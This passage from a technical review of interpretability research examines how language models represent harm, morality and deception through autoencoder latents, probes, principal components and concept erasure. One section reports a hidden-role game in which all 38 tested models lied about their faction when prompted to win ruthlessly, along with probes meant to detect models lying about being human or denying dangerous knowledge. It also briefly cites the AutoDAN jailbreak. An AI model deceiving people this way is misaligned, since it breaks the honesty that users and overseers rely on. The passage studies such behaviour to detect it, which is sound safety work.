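It is less clear why the latents so often did better than the dense vector. The dense vector may include irrelevant differences between the two sets of scenarios that the latents leave out. Each method also used its own best layer, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of layer. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the strongest push along the latents lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, while the dense vector lowered it by 0.6 at most. Some of the latents' extra effect in that model could therefore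 come from disturbing it more. The review of descriptions also found no latent that clearly responded to loyalty, yet the ten latents chosen for loyalty still moved the loyalty score, so a latent can evidently help to steer a concept without being recognisably about it.

As a further check, Yu and colleagues pushed models from authority towards care and tested them on a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. Their responses shifted as predicted in 76% of cases. On a single question about political ideology, only 4 of the 14 models shifted as predicted.

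### Latents labelled as deception

If a latent represents deception as something the model does, it should fire when the model lies, and turning it down should make lying less likely. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions with a hidden-role game. The prompt gives the model a record of five invented rounds and tells it that it secretly leads the minority faction, which wins if the other players elect the model president. In the sixth round, two players ask the model directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once.

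To test the first prediction, DeLeeuw and colleagues examined public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, in which an AI system had labelled the latents. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the expected latents activated reliably, and its label was about secrecy in interactions.

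For the second, they used a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B made by the interpretability company Goodfire. They turned more than 100 latents with labels related to deception as far down, and in some cases as far up, as the software allowed, but the model kept lying about its faction. Turning down a latent about bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

Several explanations fit these results:

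- The automatic labels may be wrong, or too broad.
- The latents may represent deception as a subject, so that they fire on a story about a con artist but not when the model itself makes a false statement.
- Lying in a game may not involve a deception feature at all. The prompt asks for ruthless play, and a false claim about one's role is simply a good move.
- Deception may be spread over many latents, so that turning down one leaves the others to do the work.

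Only the last explanation concerns splitting. If the researchers turned the latents down one at a time, as their description suggests, the experiment can't rule that explanation out. Turning down all hundred together would be a better test, although it could easily damage the model's ability to write. The researchers call their findings preliminary, with 2 to 30 games per model.

They had more success in a second setting, insider trading, where they ignored the latents' labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and all others, which they called refusals. Plots of the latents' overall activity separated trades from refusals. The latents that differed most between these two groups had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "financial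 trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns".

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the latents capture ethical decision-making. A simpler explanation is that they respond to differences in the text, since placing a trade involves writing an order with a quantity and refusing does not. A fairer comparison would use legal and illegal trades written in the same format. As it stands, the experiment doesn't identify any latent for deception or wrongdoing.

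### Probes on latents and on activations

A probe avoids the problem of labels because it can use any combination of latents that helps. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes trained on a model's activations with probes trained on an autoencoder's latents. They used layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and a public dictionary with 131,072 latents. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset with three kinds of lie: fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

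The probes were tested on four quite different sets of lies. In the first, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it denies knowing the user's gender. In the third, it answers multiple-choice questions about biology and computer security in a harmful context, and a lie is an answer that contradicts what it otherwise believes. In the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

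The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary linear probe and for a reference probe. The reference probe was trained on half of each test set, after the model was asked in a follow-up question whether its last response was deceptive. It indicates how well a probe could do if it were trained on the kind of lie it is tested on.

| Test set | Linear probe: activations | Linear probe: latents | Reference probe: activations | Reference probe: latents |
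| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that latents do about as well as activations, but no better. The ordinary probes are weak evidence for this, because three of the four results are at or below chance, and two methods that both fail will get similar results. The reference probes are better evidence, because they detected lies well in at least the first set, and the latents matched the activations there too. So the autoencoder seems to have kept most of the information about lying that a probe can use. It did not make that information easier to find, which was one of the hopes for splitting activations into interpretable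 parts.

The results for the fourth set are odd because a score below 0.5 means the probe rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The effect was much stronger in another model, Mistral Small 24B, where a linear probe on the activations scored 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the representation of direct fabrication reverses when the model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge.

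If that is right, no single deception direction covers both cases. But the probe may have learned something else that goes along with lying in the training data. Fabrications and exaggerations add content, for example, while denials are short and add none. A probe that had partly learned to detect confident, detailed answers would reverse the labels on the fourth set without having found a deception direction. Training on omissions alone gave the best results on this set at both layers tested, which fits either explanation.

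These probes used every latent in the dictionary, so the results don't show how many latents are needed to detect a lie. Sparse probing, which Chanin and colleagues used for first letters, would give that number, but it needs a task on which the full probe works well, and only the first of these four comes close. None of the datasets tests whether a probe can detect harmful intent. Two of them place the model in harmful contexts, but the probe had to detect whether the model lied, not whether the request was dangerous.

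### Tracing one harm latent across sizes

A direct test of splitting for a value concept would follow a single harm latent through a series of dictionaries that differ only in size. A first attempt could use Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, in which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption, since they include sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. A better test would be to train a new series of dictionaries, with 4,096, 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents, on one layer of an instruction-trained model of similar size.

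Each size would need three training runs with different random starts, to show how much the latents vary at a fixed size. Each run would be repeated at two L0 settings, one fixed across sizes and one that grows with the dictionary, for a total of 24 dictionaries. Both settings are needed because Peng and colleagues found that some apparent effects of size disappear when more latents may be active. The training text should include conversations between users and an assistant, which Templeton and colleagues left out, because refusals happen in those conversations.

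The test texts would cover eight kinds of harm, such as violence, threats, blackmail and fraud, with 500 texts for each. If a latent fires on 90% of 500 texts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a moderate hole in its coverage. Each kind would also need harmless texts on similar subjects, such as a surgeon's account of a stabbing or a bank's advice on fraud. The test should separate harmful texts that describe harm, ask for help with it or provide that help, since the deception results suggest that a latent may respond to only one of these.

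In the smallest dictionary, the researcher would look for the latent that best separates harmful from harmless texts and check that it fires on all eight kinds. If it fires on only three, it is a latent for those three kinds, and the researcher would have to search again. In each larger dictionary, the researcher would then collect related latents by similarity of direction, by whether they fire on the same texts, and by their estimated effect on refusals. Bhalla and colleagues found that direction alone is unreliable.

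What happens to the broad latent, kind by kind, would distinguish the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Broad harm latent in the larger dictionary | Narrow latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | no latent fires on all or most of the kinds | together cover the kinds that the old latent covered |
| Absorption | still present, but silent on kinds that have their own latent | fire in its place and write part of the harm direction |
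| Added detail | still fires on all eight kinds | fire alongside it |
| Retraining noise | varies as much between random starts as between sizes | vary in the same way |

Suppose the broad latent fires on 90% of blackmail texts when the dictionary has 16,384 latents but on only 20% when it has 65,536, while it fires on 90% of violence texts in both. If a blackmail latent in the larger dictionary fires on most of the texts that the broad one misses, and removing the harm direction from that latent reduces refusals, this is absorption. Stitching would be a poor test here, because the latents for kinds of harm in the invented example fall almost exactly on the boundary between "novel" and "reconstruction".

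The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also predicts that common kinds of harm will get their own latents before rare ones. A kind that appears once in every 150,000 tokens should probably have no latent of its own at 65,536 latents and be more likely than not to have one at 262,144, provided that most of the latents are live. If rare kinds got latents first, something other than frequency would be driving the splits.

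At each dictionary size, the researcher would record two numbers: how many latents respond to harm, and how many independent directions those latents write when reconstructing harmful texts. For the circle of harms, the first number could rise from 3 to 32 while the second stayed at three. In a real model, that result would mean the extra latents came from the dictionary. If the second number also rose, and the new directions reduced the reconstruction error on harmful texts the autoencoder had not seen, the larger dictionaries would be recovering real variation in how the model represents harm.

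## Estimating dimension from principal components

Effective rank is the number of principal components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance, and measuring it doesn't require an autoencoder. For harm, this kind of analysis has given estimates from 1 to 119. Much of that range comes from choices researchers make before the calculation.

### From a set of vectors to a number

The procedure has four steps:

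1. Collect the vectors. They can be activations for a set of texts, or directions that the researcher has already estimated, such as one probe direction for each kind of harm.
2. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each one, or leave them as they are.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation that returns perpendicular directions and a number σ for each. Direction i holds a share σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the total.
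4. Add up the shares, largest first, until they reach the threshold.

Suppose half of the texts in the harm example are harmful, and the circle has a radius of about 0.35 instead of 1. After centring, the coordinate h accounts for 80% of the variance, and u and v account for 10% each. The effective rank is one at a threshold of 80%, two at 90% and three at 95%.

The mix of texts also affects the result. If 90% of the texts are harmful, h is nearly always 1, so it varies less and the shares become 44%, 28% and 28%. Now even a threshold of 80% gives three dimensions. If every text is harmful, h doesn't vary and the estimate is two.

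Decomposing activations into principal components usually gives a high estimate of a concept's dimension, because texts differ in many ways unrelated to the concept. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, reports such a decomposition for the model Qwen3-4B. The first 42 components accounted for 64% of the variance in the activations for its prompts, and the first 119 accounted for 95%. These components reflect the prompts' topics, length and style as well as their harmfulness.

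Decomposing probe directions avoids most of this, since each probe has already reduced its examples to a single direction. But the number of components can't exceed the number of probes, so six probes give at most six components, however the model represents the concept.

### The moral direction in BERT

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of using principal components to study a value concept. The researchers chose 64 verbs, ranging from "murder" and "torture" to "thank" and "smile", and put each into ten questions such as "Should I …?" They used a version of Google's language model BERT to turn each question into a vector, then averaged the ten vectors for each verb. The first principal component of these averages ran roughly from bad actions to good ones, and they named it the "moral direction".

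The first component explained 25.64% of the variance. This is the largest share of any component, though Schramowski and colleagues call it the majority. People's answers to similar questions are better evidence for a moral direction. Positions along the first component correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants. The second and third components had almost no correlation with the students' answers. Scores along the first component also identified the more acceptable of two statements in 84% of 966 pairs. Some scores were odd, with "eating meat" scoring the same as "stealing".

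The choice of verbs helped produce this result. Most of the 64 describe something clearly good or clearly bad, so moral differences account for much of the variation among them. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random sets of common verbs, the first component explained only 14–15% of the variance, and its correlations with human judgements were 0.64, 0.60 and zero.

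The first five components for the random verbs together held 42–44% of the variance. No later component can hold more than the fifth, so meeting a 90% threshold would require at least 14 components. BERT can therefore have a useful moral direction even though its vectors for these questions vary in many other ways. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component was less dominant than in BERT even for the chosen verbs, with 12% of the variance compared with 8% for the second.

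### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that harm is low-dimensional. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one for each kind of harm in a public dataset, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to separate 10 prompts of its own kind from 10 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and served as a common baseline. The probes' average accuracy on held-out data was 0.90.

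Shah and colleagues then decomposed the 55 weight vectors without centring them. At a threshold of 95%, the effective rank was one in every layer except the second-to-last. They concluded that the 55 kinds of harm lie close to a single line.

Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. For each kind of harm, they removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, so each kind of harm was readable along at least two directions. The effective rank of the original probes doesn't capture this, because each probe returns only one direction.

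The new probes also pointed mostly in the same direction. Their effective rank was one in every layer at a threshold of 84%, though in no layer at 95%. The 55 kinds of harm therefore seem to share a second direction, which could be another aspect of harm or a difference in style between the harmful prompts and the Alpaca ones. The circle of harms would give a different result. If the original probes had all pointed along h, removing it would leave each kind of harm at its own place on the circle. The new probes would then point in directions all round the circle, and no component would hold more than half of the total.

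Some evidence suggests that the probes learned something other than harm. For some of the probes, Shah and colleagues listed the highest-scoring words in a collection of toxic text. The lists for weapons and data theft, from different layers, were nearly the same and included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When the researchers grouped the probes' weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broader categories of harm no better than chance. The probes' average accuracy on prompts from other datasets was 0.65.

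#### Removing the harm directions

If these directions drove the model's handling of harmful requests, removing them should change its responses. Shah and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful prompts, with another model judging whether each response was safe:

| Removed from Llama | Safe responses | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| All 55 directions | 0.91 | 0.51 |
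| First component only | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The change from 0.89 to 0.91 is a difference of two responses. If removing all 55 directions does almost nothing, removing one of them will also do almost nothing, whatever the rank. The researchers nevertheless treat the similar results for the two removals as support for an effective rank of one. In a version that used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, removing all the directions raised the share of safe responses to 0.94, compared with 0.92 for removing only the first component. The researchers attribute the small effect to further complexities of harmfulness that the removal misses, which fits the success of the new probes.

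Pushing activations along the first component, away from harm, had a much larger effect. At the best setting, all 100 of Llama's responses were safe. The method also reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 94% to 50%. AutoDAN is an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the model complies. On Qwen2 7B, the same method left AutoDAN's success rate at 100%.

### When one component holds 95%

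The share held by the first component follows directly from how similar the directions are. Take k vectors of length one, and suppose that every pair has the same positive cosine similarity c. The squared length of their sum is

k + k(k − 1)c = k[1 + (k − 1)c]

because each of the k vectors contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes c. By symmetry, the first component points along this sum. The dot product of each vector with the sum is 1 + (k − 1)c, and dividing by the length of the sum gives the vector's coordinate along the first component. Squaring these coordinates and adding them up gives 1 + (k − 1)c. The total squared length of all k vectors is k, so the first component's share is

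[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

The other k − 1 components each hold a share of (1 − c)/k. If the cosines vary between pairs, the first component holds at least the share the formula gives for their mean.

For 55 vectors, a share of 95% requires 1 + 54c = 52.25, so c must be about 0.949. An effective rank of one therefore means the probes for racial hate, employment scams and weapons were typically within about 18 degrees of each other. This calculation assumes weight vectors of equal length, but Shah and colleagues decomposed the raw weights, so longer vectors counted for more.

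#### The common baseline

The common harmless prompts could account for part of this agreement. Suppose that each probe direction resembles a difference in means and consists of two perpendicular parts. One part, of length b, is the same for all 55 kinds because it reflects how harmful prompts in general differ from the ten harmless ones. The other, of length a, is peculiar to one kind and perpendicular to the corresponding parts for all the others. The cosine similarity between two such directions is

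b² / (a² + b²)

If a and b are equal, this gives 0.5. To reach 0.95, the common part must be about 4.4 times as long as the individual part.

Harmfulness could produce a shared component of that size, but so could any other difference between the harm dataset and Alpaca. All 55 probes also use the same ten Alpaca prompts, so any quirk of those prompts affects every probe in the same way. If the ten were unusually short, every probe could score longer prompts as more harmful. A better test would give each kind of harm its own harmless prompts, matched for topic and style.

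The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because there were only ten prompts per kind. The researchers used every token as data and kept 10% of the data for testing. If they divided the data by prompt, the test set for each kind held about one harmful prompt and one harmless one. If they divided it by token, the test set contained tokens from prompts that were also used in training.

#### What centring removes

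Subtracting the average probe direction would remove whatever the probes share, which here is almost everything. If the remaining parts were unrelated, they would spread equally across 54 dimensions, and reaching 95% of the variance would take 52 components. The same probes could then give an estimate of 1 or 52 dimensions, depending on whether the researcher centred them.

Whether to centre depends on the question. An uncentred decomposition includes what the kinds of harm have in common, while a centred one describes only how they differ. In the original harm example, with a radius of one, the direction for each kind is proportional to (1, cos θ, sin θ). Without centring, the components account for 50%, 25% and 25% of the total squared length, and the effective rank at 95% is three. Centring removes the shared component h and reduces the effective rank to two.

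### Six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, paired each moral sentence with its own neutral counterpart, similar in length, structure and topic, instead of using a shared baseline. The main experiments used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. They covered the five moral foundations described earlier, plus liberty, with one probe per foundation, each trained on 32 sentence pairs. All six probes classified their 16 test sentences perfectly in at least one layer.

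After centring, the six directions had an effective rank of five in every layer, at a threshold of 90%. Five is the highest rank that six centred vectors can have, because they add up to zero and so any five of them determine the sixth. The effective rank was also five before the model had received any training, when the probes performed at chance. The result therefore does not show that the model has a rich representation of morality.

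Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the ceiling and claims only that a rank of five rules out a collapse onto a single moral direction. But a rank of five doesn't rule that out, because centring removes nearly everything the directions share. Six directions with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.99 could still leave five equal components. The evidence against a collapse is the directions' mean cosine similarity of 0.26.

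To interpret this figure, Reblitz-Richardson trained similar probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The mean cosine between these probes was 0.013 with matched neutral sentences, but 0.53 when they shared one pool of 40 neutral statements. Sharing a baseline can therefore make unrelated concepts look more alike than the moral foundations do. Shah and colleagues' probes had a baseline of just ten prompts.

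These three cases also test the formula for the first component. The last two columns below give the effective rank at 95%, assuming all pairs within a set are equally similar.

| Directions | Mean cosine | First component: formula | First component: measured | Rank, uncentred | Rank, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six non-moral concepts, matched neutrals | 0.013 | 17.8% | 18.3% | 6 | 5 |
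| Six moral foundations | 0.26 | 38.3% | 38.8% | 6 | 5 |
| Six non-moral concepts, shared neutrals | 0.53 | 60.8% | 61.2% | 6 | 5 |
| 55 kinds of harm | about 0.95 (inferred) | 95% | at least 95% in most layers | 1 | 52 |

The formula is within half a percentage point of the measured share in all three cases. The effective rank is the same for all three sets, even though the members of one set have almost nothing in common and those of another have a great deal, so the mean cosine is much more informative here. The size of the first component is the mean cosine in another form, so a large first component adds no independent evidence of a shared direction.

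The moral foundations seem to share something that the non-moral concepts lack, but it may be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal also tend to be emotional. Only one of the six non-moral concepts, sentiment, is closely related to emotion, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a direction common to emotional text. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a comparison with emotional but non-moral sentences, which would help settle this.

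Loyalty and authority were the most similar foundations in the middle of the model, and their directions also nearly coincided in the models that Yu and colleagues studied. The foundations showed no sign of the two groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, which are care, fairness and liberty, and loyalty, authority and sanctity. However, there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the test could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance.

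#### The limits of 32 pairs

Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. Many different directions can separate so few examples, so the one training finds will contain a good deal of noise. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the same pairs, the new directions had an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 with the originals in the middle and later layers.

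Noise of this kind makes directions look less alike. If each estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one and the errors are independent, a true similarity of 0.41 would appear as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.26. The choice of method matters about as much. In the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 for probes, which corresponds to a first component of 35%, and 0.41 for differences in means, which corresponds to 51%.

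Small samples therefore distort the estimates in these two studies in opposite ways. With matched neutral sentences, each direction has its own errors, which make the directions differ more and the concept look higher-dimensional. A common baseline makes the concept look lower-dimensional, because errors from the harmless prompts affect every direction equally. More data would reduce both effects and might bring the estimates closer together.

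A comparison with published moral vignettes suggests that noise and differences between datasets are large. Reblitz-Richardson estimated each foundation's direction in the larger OLMo-2 7B from five vignettes and compared it with the direction from the original sentences. The two directions for the same foundation had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original dataset had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.41 by the same method. So the direction for care depended more on the dataset than on whether the sentences were about care or fairness. Five vignettes are very few, but the result still makes it difficult to treat any of these directions as the model's own direction for care.

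### Moral dilemmas

If the six foundation directions covered most of what the model represents about morality, the directions for dilemmas should lie mostly within the space spanned by those six. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 short scenarios, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one conflict between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. One probe per pair learned to separate that pair's scenarios from matched neutral sentences.

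On average, the plane spanned by a dilemma's own two foundations contained 9.1% of the squared length of the dilemma's direction, compared with 3.9% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.27 compared with 0.20 for those that shared none. These differences show that the foundations play some part in how the model represents dilemmas, but even the space spanned by all six foundations contained only 10.9% of the squared length.

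Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the moral conflict itself, though there are more mundane explanations. The dilemmas are short stories and the original sentences are plain statements, and the paper attributes much of the separation between the two sets of directions to this difference in style. Noise must also account for some of the separation, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. If an estimated direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, about half of its squared length is error.

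The dilemmas also show that the effective rank can depend on the researcher's list of concepts. Six foundation probes can give at most six components, but adding the 15 dilemma probes raises the limit to 21. Since the new directions lie mostly outside the span of the old ones, the effective rank would probably rise well above six. A longer list of moral situations could increase it again, just as a larger dictionary increases the number of latents.

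### Small components that still carry information

An effective rank leaves out small components even if they are useful. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured what such components can contribute. They studied why language models answer harmful requests in languages such as Swahili and Khmer when they would refuse the same requests in English.

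For each of ten languages with plenty of text online, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. They decomposed these ten directions, kept between one and ten components, and trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations' coordinates along them. They then tested it on six languages with little text online. The table gives the F1 scores, averaged over different amounts of training data from the target language, from none to 64 examples each of harmful and harmless prompts:

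| Components | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.866 | 0.781 | 0.680 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.768 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.713 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.810 |

One component accounted for most of the performance, but all three models did better with ten. Adding the second and third components raised the average score by only 0.003, while adding the fourth and fifth raised it by 0.021. The fourth and fifth were more useful for detecting harm even though they explained less of the variation among the directions, so a variance threshold could easily have discarded them.

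The ten directions came from ten languages, not ten kinds of harm, so the smaller components describe how the harm direction changes between languages. They don't show that harm has ten dimensions. Some of them may help the classifier identify the language and adjust its threshold, which would be useful because harmful prompts in the six test languages scored lower along the main direction. Adding nine random directions to the first component would show how much of the improvement comes from having more coordinates of any kind.

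The advantage of ten components also depended on the test. On two other safety benchmarks, a single direction did best for Qwen and Gemma after Aziz and colleagues set its threshold using one harmful and one harmless example, but the ten components did better for Llama.

Although the classifier used ten components, a single direction had a strong effect on refusals. Aziz and colleagues pooled the prompts from the ten languages and removed the difference in means from one middle layer. Refusals of harmful prompts in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Shah and colleagues removed 55 harm directions from the same version of Llama and still got safe responses to about 90% of harmful prompts. To make Llama safer, Aziz and colleagues added their harm direction, whereas Shah and colleagues subtracted theirs. The main direction from the 55 probes is therefore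 probably not the one Llama relies on when it refuses.

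## Estimating dimension from what must be erased

Erasure rank is the number of directions a researcher must remove from the activations before a probe does no better than a guess that ignores the activations. It depends on what a probe can predict from the activations, not on how much variance each direction explains. For linear probes, the rank is weak evidence about the concept, because the researcher's list of labels limits how high it can be.

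### Removing one probe direction at a time

To remove a direction w of length one, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

x′ = x − (w · x)w

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built a procedure on this step, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
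3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe beats guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with a yes/no label every round removes exactly one dimension.

They tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 each of male-associated, female-associated and neutral words. A linear classifier initially distinguished male from female words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of erasure and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "she" and "he", left it at 80.7%. For biographies encoded with BERT, they trained 300 classifiers in sequence. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

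If that were right, even a two-way distinction would be very high-dimensional. Later work showed that removing one direction does the same job.

### When a linear probe fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes fail exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To prove that equal means are sufficient, they use the fact that a linear probe's average score on a class equals its score at the class mean. The usual training losses are convex, so replacing a set of scores with their average never raises the average loss. A probe therefore can't do better on the real activations than it would if every activation sat at its class mean. If the class means are equal, the probe can't use them to distinguish the classes, so it can do no better than ignore the activation.

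The condition also has a form that makes counting easy. Let zⱼ be 1 for texts in class j and 0 for all others. The covariance between coordinate i of the activation and this label is

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼᵢ − μᵢ)

where pⱼ is the share of texts in class j, μⱼ is the mean activation of that class and μ is the overall mean. These covariances form a matrix with one column per class, and a linear eraser has to remove every direction that the columns span. The columns always add up to zero, because the class means average out to the overall mean. With k classes, at most k − 1 columns can be independent, so the erasure rank against linear probes is at most k − 1.

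With a yes/no label, both columns lie along the difference in means, so the erasure rank is one, or zero if the means are equal. Two sample means are almost never exactly equal, so the rank is almost always one. This is no evidence that a concept is simple, because labels for harm and justice give the same rank as a meaningless label, such as whether a text has an even number of letters.

The method itself, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, computes the edit in a single step:

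r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This edit makes the label linearly unreadable with the smallest average squared change to the activations possible for an edit that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. The rescaling affects where the edited activations end up, but not how many dimensions they lose.

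Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on parts of speech in BERT, using 18 classes such as nouns and verbs. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes, so this figure reflects the list of classes rather than how BERT represents grammar. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance afterwards.

### One dataset, 1 or 55 dimensions

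If a researcher labels the texts from the previous section only as harmful or harmless, the erasure rank is one. If the labels are the 55 kinds of harm plus harmless, there are 56 classes and the rank can be as high as 55. In practice it would almost certainly be 55, because sampling noise alone keeps 56 estimated means from fitting into a smaller space. To get a lower number, the researcher would have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore, which is the same kind of threshold that effective rank needs.

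The invented harm concept, whose kinds are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, shows what the rank can recover without noise.

| Labels | Ceiling (k − 1) | Erasure rank, linear probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, harmless | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite kinds, harmless | 2 | 2 |
| Eight kinds, no harmless texts | 7 | 2 |
| Eight kinds, harmless | 8 | 3 |

With the yes/no label, the difference in means is (1, 0, 0), so removing the coordinate h makes the two means equal. With eight kinds plus harmless, the nine means vary along all three dimensions, so the rank equals the span dimension. The ceiling of eight doesn't matter here because the example model has only three dimensions.

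After the yes/no erasure, a probe that can square its inputs can still detect harm easily. Every harmless text is at the centre of the circle and every harmful one is at a distance of 1, so u² + v² separates them perfectly.

A linear cut-off can still do better than chance. The rule "flag the text if u is above 0.01" flags nearly half of the harmful texts and none of the harmless ones, which gives almost 75% accuracy if half of the texts are harmful. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the convex losses that probes minimise in training, not to the accuracy of every possible cut-off. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) use a stricter standard, based on how many mistakes the best linear classifier makes, and equal means don't always meet it.

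A linear probe for one kind of harm also still works after the erasure. Violent texts are all at u = 1 and harmless ones at u = 0, so a probe fitted to only those two groups separates them without error. The erasure hides harm only on average over all kinds. Ravfogel and colleagues warn of the same problem with gender, which may be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but detectable among those of nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that after LEACE, the AUROC for the erased attribute within subgroups was still 0.77 on one dataset and between 0.86 and 0.90 on another.

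#### Truthfulness in separate domains

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) applies LEACE to several domains of truthfulness. Erasing the true/false distinction in one domain brought new probes for that domain down to chance, but new probes for the other domains did about as well as before. The paper concludes that kinds of truthfulness share some directions but not others. It also uses a variant of INLP to remove 21 general directions before examining the directions specific to each domain.

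The LEACE result rules out a single direction that all domains share exactly, but it is weaker evidence against a large overlap. Suppose the mean differences for two domains have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Projecting out the first leaves the second with √(1 − 0.81), or about 44%, of its length, which may be enough for a new probe. To measure the overlap, a researcher would have to apply the second domain's original probe without retraining it, or report the cosine directly.

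### Why repeated removal takes so many directions

INLP overshoots because a probe's direction usually differs from the difference in means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain this for the support vector machine, the linear classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so only the points nearest the gap determine the probe's direction, while the means depend on all the points.

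If the probe direction has a cosine of c with the difference in means, removing that direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the difference. At c = 0.5, 87% remains. If every later probe has the same cosine with the remaining difference, it takes 21 rounds to bring the difference below 5% of its original length. At c = 0.3, it takes 64. In both cases a single vector separates the two means, so the number of rounds measures how poorly the probes align with that vector.

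Small samples add noise to the probe's direction, which lowers c. This probably partly explains why Shah and colleagues could still train accurate second probes after removing the first probe direction for each kind of harm. Their result doesn't show that linear erasure of each kind needs two directions.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues' own method, Mean Projection, removes the difference in means directly. It needs one projection for a yes/no label and k − 1 for k classes. When they repeated the gender experiments on GloVe, one projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15. INLP had also raised the correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, but adding random projections after Mean Projection gave the same improvement. So the later rounds of INLP had much the same effect on the space as deleting directions at random.

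*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides a comparison on a concept closer to honesty, namely whether a model's answer is correct. It uses INLP and a method called RLACE, which searches for the projection that best hides the label. The table gives the AUROC of a probe for correctness:

| Model | Before | One direction removed (RLACE) | 32 rounds of INLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
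| GPT-2 Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

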